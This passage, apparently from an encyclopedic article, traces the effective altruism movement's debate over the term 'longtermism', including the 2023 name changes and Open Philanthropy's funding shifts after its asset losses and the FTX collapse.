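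The debate most clearly influenced the name changes of 2023. Townsend said that posts including Zabel's had persuaded Giving What We Can, and Zabel led the team that dropped "Longtermism" from its title. Barnes's explanation, that organisations changed names for appearances, is harder to test because few would admit it. If that was their motive, they were guessing that the new terms would work better. Moss wrote in the same discussion that this was very uncertain and that his team was still seeking money to find out. Open Philanthropy recommended $88,240 for such tests. The first published results came a year after the name changes and ranked longtermism last.

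Funding also changed for reasons unrelated to the choice of name. *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*, by Open Philanthropy's chief executive (Berger, 2024), describes two of them. The funder's assets fell by about half during 2022, largely because of the price of Meta's shares, and by early 2024 were still about a quarter below their earlier level. The FTX Future Fund, which Open Philanthropy had expected to give away tens of billions of dollars, also collapsed, cutting the forecast of future spending on catastrophic risks by more than half. Berger explains that this made new grants more valuable. Where Open Philanthropy lacks clear data, it assumes logarithmic returns, so the next dollar does more good when total spending is lower. If a field expected $20 billion and now expects $9 billion, for example, the next dollar does about 2.2 times as much good.

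The fall in assets pushed in the same direction. Most global health projects are close to Open Philanthropy's standard for funding, so raising it slightly excludes many of them. Projects against catastrophic risks vary more, and the best of them pass easily. Berger adds that the speed of AI progress made him expect more transformative outcomes. All of these reasons would have applied under the portfolio's old name, and Berger does not list the change of name as one. By March 2024 Open Philanthropy had hired more staff for catastrophic risks but had not yet increased its spending on them by much.

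The FTX scandal damaged the name "effective altruism" more directly than it damaged "longtermism". Zabel thought in 2023 that EA's reputational advantage over existential risk had shrunk a lot and might be gone. Some people with long ties to the movement began to call themselves only "EA adjacent". Nanda (2025), in *Neel Nanda's Quick takes*, made a point of saying he still identified as an effective altruist. He had wanted to leave the movement's moral philosophy out of its recruiting, but he did not think a fraud was a reason to give up the idea of working out how to do good and doing it.

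Alexander's three examples of long-term branding fared differently. The FTX Future Fund ended in bankruptcy, for reasons unrelated to the debate over wording. MacAskill's book on longtermism kept its readers. The Long-Term Future Fund still had its name in November 2023, when Arepo mentioned it to Barnes in doubting that the movement was moving away from longtermism.
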